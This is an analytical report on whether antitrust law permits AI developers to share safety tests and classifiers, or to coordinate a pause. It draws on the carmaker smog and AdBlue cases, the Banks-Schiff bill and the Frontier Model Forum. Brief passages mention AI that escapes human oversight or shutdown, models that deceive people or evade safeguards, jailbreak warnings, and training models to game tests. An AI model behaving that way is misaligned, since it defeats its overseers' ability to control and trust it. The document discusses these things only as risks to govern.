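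Volvo acted alone when it gave away its seat belt design, but American carmakers shared their pollution controls by agreement. In 1955 the members of the Automobile Manufacturers Association signed a cross-licence, a contract that let each company use the others' patents on these controls without paying royalties. The Justice Department later sued them for it.

The department filed the suit in January 1969 against the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying patents from outsiders. The alleged conspiracy lasted from 1953 to 1969, according to Pop History Dig, a history website.

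A free cross-licence spreads inventions quickly, but a company gains no lead from an invention it has to share with its rivals. If the companies also promise to introduce new equipment at the same time, none can embarrass the others by moving first. A regulator who asks what is technically possible will then hear the same answer from all of them.

The dates in California fit the government's suspicion. State law made exhaust controls compulsory only after officials had approved at least two workable devices. The carmakers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models, but after the state approved four devices from outside companies in 1964, they equipped their 1966 models. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports that the suit alleged they acted only because of this outside competition, and that the government also accused them of using the cross-licence to limit what they paid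 outsiders for patents.

The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and nobody proved the conspiracy in court. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's decision in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). After eight months of negotiations, the companies accepted a consent decree (a court order that both sides agree to without a trial) but refused to admit liability. Several states and cities objected, because an admission would have helped them claim damages. The court still approved the decree in October 1969.

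Private plaintiffs did not settle the facts either. According to the 1973 decision *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, they conceded that their case did not involve proving any specific delay. It therefore remains uncertain how much the agreement slowed pollution control. The carmakers' change of schedule is suspicious, but they might have been cautious about an unproven technology until the state forced them to use it.

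Chrysler had warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, and AI developers now make a similar complaint. Chrysler had a point, because the original decree probably prevented some useful cooperation as well as collusion. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree prohibited the carmakers from sharing confidential information about their emission controls.

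The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California later relaxed this restriction in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), letting companies share technology as long as they made separate decisions about using it. The judgment allowed otherwise lawful joint research but still banned agreements to delay installing devices or to limit their development. It also required the carmakers to license the older patents from their 1955 agreement, free of charge, to anyone who asked.

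### The AdBlue case

European regulators dealt with a similar agreement in 2021, and this time the companies admitted their part in it. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Carmakers can remove much of this pollution by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea, into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but empties the tank sooner, so carmakers have to fit a larger tank or ask drivers to refill more often.

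Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss the technology. The European Commission found that between June 2009 and October 2014 the companies agreed on the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance between refills. They also shared estimates of how much of the fluid their cars would use. Each company then knew that the others would not try to win customers by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they all had the technology to do so.

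In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have paid about €727 million, but escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for holding back technical development, without any price fixing, so it reduced the fines by 20%. Because the Commission treated the agreement as harmful to competition by its nature, it did not have to measure any extra pollution.

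The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation it did not object to. They could standardise the filler opening on the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop a software platform for controlling the dose. These measures helped the technology work without limiting how well any company used it.

### Floors and ceilings

Developers who promise to block at least 95% of the dangerous requests in a test have agreed on a floor, a minimum that leaves each of them free to do more. If they also promise not to block more than 95%, or not to advertise a better result, they have agreed on a ceiling as well, the most that any of them will do.

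An agreement that set a ceiling on safety would prevent developers from attracting customers by being safer than their competitors. That would remove much of the private benefit that could persuade a developer to pay for a classifier, so the agreement would be bad even if antitrust law allowed it.

Minimum standards can also harm competition. If the required testing costs $10 million a year, a company that earns $10 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one that earns $50 million spends 20%. Larger companies may support an expensive test partly for this reason. A standards body could reduce the problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue and requiring costly tests only for models with dangerous capabilities.

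A minimum safety standard can become the most that companies do, even without an agreement among them. King and Lenox suspected that a common chemical-safety code made good and bad companies look alike, which gave them less reason to improve. Antitrust law can do little about this when each company independently decides to stop at the minimum. A standards body could help by publishing several grades, as the AILuminate benchmark does, so that developers gain from exceeding the minimum.

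### What US law already protects

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Congress has protected some joint work since 1984 through a research law it later expanded twice.

| Law | Who benefits | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research Act (1984) | Companies that do research, development or testing together | Excludes exchanges of prices, costs and similar information that the research doesn't need |
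| National Cooperative Research and Production Act (1993) | Companies that also produce something together | Limits the damages protection for production to ventures with their main facilities in the US, among other conditions |
| Standards Development Organization Advancement Act (2004) | Bodies that write voluntary standards by open, balanced procedures, with consensus and a right of appeal | Does not extend to the companies taking part in the body |

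Courts must judge the protected activities by the rule of reason, even those that would otherwise be illegal per se. A group that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting also limits its liability to the plaintiff's actual losses, and a plaintiff who brings a frivolous claim may have to pay the group's legal costs. MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, has filed such notices. None of these laws gives complete immunity, so the government can still sue and a court can still order the companies to stop.

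The gap in the 2004 law could matter a great deal to AI developers. If a dispute like *Allied Tube* arose today, a standards body that had given notice would owe at most the actual loss of $3.8 million, but a company that manipulated the body's vote could still owe triple that, or $11.4 million. A small club of developers might not qualify as a standards body, because the law requires open and balanced procedures. Its members could seek protection for their joint research under the 1984 law. However, Felstead points out that the research laws exclude agreements that restrict output, so their protection would not cover a coordinated pause and might not cover a rule against releasing models that fail a test.

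Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC has a similar procedure. The Justice Department can respond quickly, as in April 2020, when it took about a week to answer medical suppliers who were cooperating on protective equipment. A letter covers only the conduct described in the request and does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments.

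The Justice Department can also change its position. In a 2015 letter, it told IEEE, the organisation that writes the Wi-Fi standards, that it did not plan to challenge a new patent policy. In 2020, under different leadership, it issued a supplement that criticised how people had used the letter and warned that the policy might discourage innovation. An AI body that expected to change its tests every few months would have to write its request for a letter broadly or keep requesting new ones.

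### The EU's conditions for standards

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts some whose benefits outweigh the harm. The European Commission's guidelines, which it revised in 2023, give standards bodies a safe harbor, a rule that protects defined conduct from legal liability or from part of it. An agreement on a standard will normally be lawful if it meets four conditions:

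- any interested company can take part
- the procedure is transparent
- nobody has to follow the standard
- every company can get access to it on FRAND terms

A body that doesn't meet one of these conditions may still be within the law, but it has to show that the agreement doesn't harm competition in practice or that the benefits justify the harm.

A telecom body loses little by making its standard optional, but an optional AI safety standard might achieve very little. If an AI body made its standard binding on members, it would lose the ordinary safe harbor. A body open only to a few frontier developers would usually fail the safe harbor's condition on participation too.

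The Commission's 2023 guidelines have a separate safe harbor for sustainability standards, which seems to suit safety better. It lets participants bind themselves to a standard, provided that outsiders don't have to join and participants remain free to exceed it, so the standard sets a floor and not a ceiling. The procedure must also be open, participants must not share unnecessary commercial information, and outsiders must have fair access to the standard. The standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the companies it covers have no more than 20% of the market.

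The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and other social aims, but it is unclear whether a filter against weapons requests would qualify. If the safe harbor didn't apply, developers would have to show that their own customers shared fairly in the benefits. Benefits to the wider public count only if those customers make up a substantial part of the people who gain. ChatGPT has so many users that they might meet this test, but the customers of a specialised business tool probably would not.

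### Publishing a common evaluation suite

A common evaluation suite carries the least legal risk if developers write the tests together, publish the method and then decide separately whether to use it. The 1984 law covers joint testing and research, and customers gain information for comparing products. The laboratory that holds the secret test questions should let every developer take the official test on the same terms.

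Test results are more competitively sensitive than test questions. A score for an unreleased model can reveal how capable it is and when it is likely to go on sale, and rivals could use this information to compete less hard. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, early information about rivals encourages restraint, so the exchange that would most improve safety in that model is also one of the hardest to defend in court. A laboratory could reduce the legal risk by alerting rivals only to specific dangers and withholding full scores until release.

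Developers should also avoid promising to use only the common tests or to withhold poor results. The 1982 smog judgment required carmakers to send the Justice Department any agreement that restricted publicity about their pollution-control research.

### Licensing a classifier

If Anthropic licensed a classifier to Google for a fee, the agreement would normally be lawful, because Google would get a product it could not use before. A promise to license on FRAND terms would reduce the legal risk further by giving smaller developers access. Without such a promise, Anthropic could probably refuse to license a rival. In CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *LeadershIP EU* (2020), the lawyers Paul Lugard and Daniel Vasbeck explain that EU law treats a refusal to license as an abuse only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the technology is indispensable and the refusal would eliminate effective competition.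 Few classifiers are likely to meet that standard while developers can train their own.

A cross-licence among all the leading developers would attract more attention, especially if it covered future inventions. The free cross-licence among SAIL's members resembles the carmakers' agreement. SAIL's cross-licence can be lawful as long as the members still compete to invent better methods and decide for themselves when to use them.

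Competing developers should also bargain separately with outside inventors. If the three developers in the earlier example agreed to pay a royalty of no more than 0.1 each, instead of 0.5, the laboratory would earn only 0.3 and might give up the research. The smog suit accused the carmakers of similar conduct, and the 1982 judgment required them to report any agreement to assess outsiders' patents jointly.

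### Setting a minimum safeguard

An agreement not to release models that block fewer than 95% of dangerous requests is riskier, because it limits what the members can sell. A court would probably apply the rule of reason if the developers had written a real safety standard and had not agreed on prices. The developers could argue that customers can't test models for themselves and will buy more AI products if they trust the minimum standard. They could not rely on the argument that competition makes developers careless, because the engineers made a similar argument and lost.

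A plaintiff might reply that a public label would inform customers just as well without keeping any model off the market. This argument would be strong for ordinary flaws, such as rude answers, because customers can decide how much they mind them. A label would do much less to prevent help with weapons, since someone planning an attack would look for a model labeled as failing. But a US court might give this difference little weight, because keeping such a model off the market would mostly protect people outside that market.

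Developers can more safely promise to have a filter in place by 1 January than to introduce it on 1 January, because the second promise stops a developer from introducing it earlier. They should also keep the right to set stricter limits and to tell customers about them.

The legally safest way to impose a binding minimum is for a government to require it. Under *Allied Tube*, companies may lobby governments together, though they may not pack a private standards meeting. Once a law sets the minimum, developers must follow it and need no agreement with each other. A regulator could then use the industry's test, as the FCC does with standards for digitally signing phone calls.

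### Denying certification to a rival

Suppose a small developer publishes its model's weights so that anyone can run the model. The standards body refuses to certify it because the standard requires developers to monitor conversations, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. The requirement may have a good safety reason, but it also removes a low-priced competitor. If the large developers wrote the requirement, a court would ask whether another safeguard could have provided the same protection.

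Refusing to certify a product is not necessarily illegal in itself. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled for the American Petroleum Institute after a manufacturer complained that the institute had been slow to certify its oil-well equipment. Buyers remained free to use uncertified equipment, and the court held that an association does not break the law merely by failing to evaluate a product favourably.

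The risk rises sharply if members agree to act on the refusal. If the cloud companies in the body jointly decided not to host uncertified models, the small developer would be in much the same position as Radiant Burners without gas. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court noted that companies face stricter scrutiny when they enforce a private standard together than when they only agree on it. A voluntary AI standard needs some penalty to discourage free-riding, but a joint penalty is the part of the arrangement most likely to be illegal. A cloud company or an insurer that decided on its own to require the certificate would face much less legal risk.

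Fair procedure would reduce the danger. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas brokerage firms without giving the firms an explanation or a hearing. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable, even though federal law expected it to police its members. FINRA, the brokerage regulator that the planned SAFA is modelled on, works under close government supervision that gives it some protection from antitrust suits, but a private AI body would have less.

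A standard-setting body could publish its requirements before testing anyone, keep competitors off the panel that decides who passes, and explain each failure in writing. A rejected developer could then appeal to an independent laboratory for a new test. The standard could also specify the result a model must achieve rather than the method, so a small developer could pass if it found a safeguard that still worked after people downloaded the weights.

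## Expert opinion and bills: does AI safety cooperation need an antitrust exemption?

US law probably lets AI developers share tests and safety features, within limits. That won't help much if company lawyers tell their engineers not to talk to competitors. Several researchers and developers believe this already happens, and some of them want Congress to exempt safety work from antitrust law.

### Do legal fears stop developers from cooperating?

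Felstead argued in November 2025 that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter developers from working together, even if their fears are not well founded. Anthropic had asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits.

Antitrust law can deter cooperation even if nobody sues. Suppose a joint project would save a developer $2 million, but its lawyers see a 1% chance of losing a case that would cost $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million, more than the project would save, so they advise against it. They may be even more cautious in practice, because their employer would blame them for a lawsuit but would hardly notice research that never took place.

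Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that employees of leading developers often say off the record that such lawyers are a central reason the companies don't cooperate more. It also quotes a 2024 prediction by the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, that risk-averse legal teams would allow little contact between ordinary employees of rival companies.

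The most specific example concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed information suggesting that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Each developer sees only some of the suspicious accounts and network addresses, so they could detect more by sharing this information. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

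This example is fairly persuasive because developers lose money when a competitor copies their models. They have a selfish reason to cooperate, so free-riding does not easily explain why they don't. Free-riding would be a much more plausible explanation if they were failing to share an expensive weapons filter.

But Meserole speaks for companies that would gain from legal protection, and the Just Security article's writers gave senators' offices input on the bill they recommend. Companies also keep legal advice confidential, so outsiders can't count the projects that lawyers have stopped.

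Developers have also cooperated without an exemption. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, and Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft helped launch the SAIL patent licence in 2026. Legal fears probably have the most effect on quick, informal contact between engineers, who can't wait for a lawyer to review every conversation.

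Removing the fear would not give developers a reason to adopt a costly safety feature either. In the three-firm example, each firm would still lose 1 by adopting the classifier.

The risk of a lawsuit became less hypothetical in September 2026. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and a public call for a slowdown is not one. But the damages could be large. If a slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $20 each, they would lose $200 million, which the law would normally triple to $600 million.

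### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on how they would judge collaborations between competitors. The agencies said they would not normally challenge a group whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, or joint research if at least three independent competitors could do similar work. Neither assurance covered agreements that are illegal in themselves, such as price fixing.

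The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal.

AI developers probably lost less than it might seem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have exceeded the 20% limit under almost any definition of their market. They might have qualified under the research rule, since Meta, SpaceXAI and others do similar work. But the guidelines were not written for AI and never bound the courts, although a worried company lawyer could have cited them.

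In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidance they should write. Just Security lists several organisations that wanted them to cover AI security. The list includes RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, which study threats to national security, and, from the free-market side, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the American Enterprise Institute's Will Rinehart. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC now at the Mercatus Center, made the same request in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*.

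The agreement among groups with such different politics is notable. But the list comes from the bill's supporters and includes only submissions on their side, so it can't show how opinion divided among everyone who replied. One listed submission came from the Law Reform Institute, through which the article's writers had developed their own legislative proposal.

By August 2026 the agencies had not issued any guidance on cooperation over AI security, and in November antitrust experts were still asking for it.

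New guidance would also be limited, because it would tell companies what the federal agencies intended to do but would not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. The same problem arose with cybersecurity. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed a law in December 2015 to protect such sharing. Just Security suggests that this law may not have changed much about what was legal, but says it made companies far more certain about what they were allowed to do.

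The comparison works well for warnings about attacks. It works less well for a rule about which models developers may release, because such a rule could keep products off the market, while telling a rival about a hacker's network address doesn't.

Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a plan. They can also limit the damages they might owe by notifying it of joint research. According to Just Security, both procedures are unsuitable for urgent AI work, because a review often takes months and notification requires a formal arrangement. This objection is weaker for a standard-setting body than for two engineers sharing information about an attack. A body with members, written rules and a work programme could file its notice before it started and then keep working under it.

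### Why a coordinated pause is the hardest case

The Anthropic Institute published an essay in 2026 about AI that could design its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company that paused alone would mostly give up its place to a competitor, possibly a less careful one. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on every laboratory to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused.

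Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, uses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show where the legal risk lies. Under the plan, which developers could organise in several ways, each frontier model is tested for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and the other developers stop working on similar models. They resume once the danger has been investigated and reduced to an agreed level.

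| Type of pause | What the developers agree to | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing, since each decides for itself under public pressure | Low |
| Through a shared auditor | Each signs a separate contract that lets the auditor test its models and trigger a pause | Moderate, because one developer's failure still holds back another's products |
| By formal agreement | All promise to stop when a model fails | High, because a court might treat it as an illegal limit on output without considering the reasons |
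| By law | Nothing, since a statute requires them to stop | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A voluntary pause is the easiest to defend but, for the reasons Anthropic gave, the least likely to last. To make a pause last, developers would have to commit to it, tell each other about failed tests, check that everyone had stopped and penalise anyone who hadn't. All of this would help a plaintiff prove that they had an agreement and what it said.

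The companies could not count on safety as a defence, because the Supreme Court rejected that defence from engineers who refused to compete on price. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company would still risk years of litigation. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reports that other American specialists shared this worry in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted to slow down. They were concerned that a collective slowdown could be an illegal agreement between competitors.

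Sharing a safety feature is much easier to defend. Suppose Google's new model fails a test for help with biological weapons. If Anthropic gives Google a better classifier, Google can fix the problem and release the model sooner, so customers have more to choose from. If all the developers have agreed on a minimum safety standard, Google has to delay the release, but Anthropic and OpenAI can keep selling their models and win some of its customers. In a coordinated pause, Anthropic and OpenAI would also have to stop work on similar models, so customers couldn't get a better model from any of the three.

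A standard-setting body could therefore share classifiers and tests without having to solve the antitrust problem that a pause would create. Requiring members to hold back any model that failed the tests would create some of the same problem, and requiring every member to stop when one member's model failed would create nearly all of it.

An American exemption would not remove the antitrust risk everywhere. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause involve laboratories in several countries, and companies that do business in Europe would still have to comply with the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition.

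### What the Banks-Schiff bill would allow

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Schiff's office, also stresses that legal uncertainty discourages developers from working together on tests and safeguards.

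The bill goes well beyond espionage. The text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers six kinds of risk:

- theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that people can no longer properly oversee or switch off
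- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these dangers
- unauthorised access that could lead to any of them or that benefits one of the four countries

Companies could share information about these risks and assist each other, including with software, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI, provided they first sent the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not have to wait for the department's approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department would have to keep the notice from the public.

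A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Only an insubstantial part of its conduct could serve any other aim. Even then, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the arrangement by showing that it was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

The text does not mention standard-setting bodies, but it is specific enough to suggest how some of their work would fare.

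| Arrangement | Likely position under the bill |
|---|---|
| Sharing the weights or training data of a weapons classifier | Protected |
| Writing a common test for help with weapons | Protected |
| Writing a common test for hate speech or discrimination | Not protected, because these are not among the six risks |
| Agreeing not to release models that fail the weapons test | Protected if the companies notify the Justice Department first |
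| Agreeing on the price of a chatbot | Not protected |
| Cloud companies jointly refusing to host uncertified models | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the bill rules out boycotts in connection with sharing information and assistance, but not in connection with agreements to limit the release or use of AI. Cloud companies might argue that refusing to host dangerous models is such a limit. They would then have to prove that they weren't trying to get rid of a cheap competitor. Because companies could easily abuse a joint penalty, Congress should decide deliberately whether to allow it.

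The exclusive-purpose requirement could also make the exemption less reassuring than its supporters hope. A developer six months behind the leader gains commercially from almost any pause, so even if it sincerely wanted to reduce the danger, it might struggle to prove that catching up had nothing to do with its decision. A developer that licensed a classifier at a profit could have similar trouble, though an ordinary licence rarely needs an exemption.

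An earlier version gave the agencies more control. In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed a similar exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), probably as an addition to the annual defence bill. Companies would have had to notify both the FTC and the Justice Department, and would have lost their protection if either agency found that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. The July bill leaves out the FTC and requires the Attorney General to prove the case for an injunction in court. This gives companies more certainty but weakens the public's check on them.

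Members of Congress often attach other proposals to the annual defence bill because it has to pass. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, though apparently only for a time. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) listed the separate House bill's last action as a referral to the Judiciary Committee on 23 July, and the bill had made no progress since its introduction.

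### The case against an exemption

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate on slowing development. The following week, FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for regulation. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, did not directly name Anthropic and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy.

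The administration's criticism had become blunter by October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is anything that keeps competitors out of a company's market. The headline attributes the phrase to the administration, not to Ferguson or any other official. By then AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

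Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". But they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership, so their disagreement with the companies is over whether such talks need an exemption.

Their suspicion is reasonable. A slowdown would tend to preserve the lead of the companies already ahead, and would save them the cost of racing each other. New safety rules might also raise costs for smaller rivals. If Congress removed the threat of antitrust suits, customers would have little protection against companies that used safety as an excuse not to compete. The government accused American carmakers of something similar in the smog case.

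The writers in Just Security reply that the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Companies would have to prove their motives, limit how they used shared information and warn the Justice Department before a delay. They could still be sued as usual for anything outside the exemption. Felstead also opposes a general exemption but thinks Congress or the agencies could create a narrow one, with conditions that exclude ordinary collusion.

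These safeguards would help, but they depend heavily on the Justice Department being willing and able to judge technical claims about AI risk. Because the notices would be secret, a small developer or a customer might not learn about a delay in time to object. Congress could improve the bill by making the notices public after a short period and ending each delay automatically unless the companies justified an extension.

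The objection is also much stronger against a pause than against sharing tests and safety features. A smaller developer gains if it can use a leading developer's classifier, but it may lose if the leaders agree on when everyone can release a model. Congress could protect the sharing of safety features and leave joint delays to a regulator.

### What the Chamber of Commerce's experts thought

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most respondents opposed a formal exemption. The most common answer was that existing law could handle the problem but guidance from the agencies would help.

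One respondent noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and wanted the agencies to answer companies' requests for advice promptly. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal an outdated law. This respondent also doubted that agencies or courts could properly weigh safety against lost competition, and thought the Supreme Court's ruling on the engineers might forbid them from trying.

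A third opposed an exemption because developers had shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe, and wanted the government to regulate models in advance. At least one respondent was open to an exemption and feared a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated explicitly without an exemption or guidance.

The Chamber assembled the panel itself and describes its members as leading experts from across the political spectrum. It quotes seven answers without naming who gave them, and uses words such as "most" instead of figures. The panel can show which arguments antitrust specialists find convincing, but not what share of all specialists would agree.

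The wording of the question also makes the result harder to interpret. Respondents could say that no exemption was needed or that "an exemption or guidance" was needed, but an exemption and guidance are very different policies. Several people rejected the choice or explained which half of an option they meant. The panel also could not judge how often company lawyers block safety work, and the main factual claim behind the call for an exemption is that they do.

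One opponent of an exemption admitted that legal fears might discourage some useful cooperation, but suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety within existing law. This is plausible for a body that writes tests and shares classifiers through an open procedure. It is less convincing for an agreement on when to release new capabilities, which is what the Chamber asked about.

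## Case reports: the bodies AI developers have set up or proposed

AI developers have already tried some of what that opponent suggested. Four of them founded an industry safety body in 2023, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body with a wider role.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum, a non-profit, supports safety research, describes good practice and helps its members share information. Only companies that build frontier models and show a commitment to safety can join, which rules out nearly all AI companies. 3GPP, by contrast, admits any company that joins one of its seven partners.

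The Forum has mostly produced written guidance. Its briefs and technical reports cover subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds and using outside assessors. They give developers a common vocabulary, and a small company can read them for free. But they set no pass mark, and the Forum doesn't certify that members follow them. The members and several philanthropists also put more than $10 million into a fund for independent safety research.

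The information-sharing agreement of March 2025 covers weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people who want to misuse them, and dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI's staff find a jailbreak that probably works on Claude too, they have an agreed way to warn Anthropic. The Forum has a good reason not to publish such warnings, because attackers would read them, but this means outsiders can't tell how many warnings members have sent or what the recipients did about them. The members' reluctance even to discuss distillation suggests that they use the agreement cautiously.

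There is little public evidence that the Forum has changed what a member does. All six members have published policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities, but the Forum may not be the reason. Anthropic published its policy only two months after the Forum began, and most of the others published theirs after 16 companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Elon Musk's xAI made the same promise and published a policy without being a member. The Forum may have made these policies better or more alike, but nobody has measured that. It has announced no penalty for a member that ignores its advice.

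### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed up that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models internally and externally before release, protecting model weights from theft, helping people recognise AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

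Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, giving credit only for conduct that a company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

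These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero, and companies have some reason to keep quiet about their security. The 17% therefore probably understates how well they protect their weights. A company could also earn credit for a policy it had published but followed badly. Because the study didn't compare the companies with similar companies that had made no commitments, it can't show whether the commitments changed their behaviour.

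In 2025, customers and regulators often couldn't find out whether a company had kept its commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies making public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify. A standards body could define the format for these disclosures.

### Hassabis's plan for testing before release

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. It would create a US standards body to choose benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that crossed the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab".

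At first, these developers would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. The standards body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It could also test whether a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write them at first, but the body would eventually keep its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the procedure had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

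Quarterly updates would suit AI much better than the five-year reviews of a formal standards organisation. But 30 days is a short time for the testing. Transluce planned six weeks just to review how OpenAI measures certain behaviour, and under Hassabis's wording, a developer could submit its model less than 30 days before release.

The plan doesn't specify who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, so a developer that disliked compulsory tests could argue indefinitely that the voluntary stage had not yet succeeded. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted independent audits and a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

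Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation became serious enough. A private body that did this without a law authorizing it would face the antitrust problems of a coordinated pause.

The proposal attracted support from people who seldom agree about regulation. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Block's Jack Dorsey endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. But they were endorsing an outline, and several run companies that might prefer a body they funded themselves.

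### What gives FINRA its power

Hassabis named FINRA as a model. FINRA (2023) describes itself as a private non-profit organisation, and the government appoints none of its board members or staff. Its power comes from compulsory membership, because most firms would have to close if they were expelled. The SEC notes that brokers don't have to join if they trade only on an exchange they belong to.

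Because expulsion is so severe, FINRA can't make the final decision on it. FINRA penalised Alpine Securities in 2022 for breaking its rules, then tried to expel the firm through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA couldn't do so until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup November 2024* (2024) explains that Alpine would otherwise have been shut out of the whole industry before any review. The ruling was preliminary, but the court thought Alpine would probably win under the private nondelegation doctrine. According to National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024), this doctrine generally requires a government body to supervise a private one that regulates under a statute.

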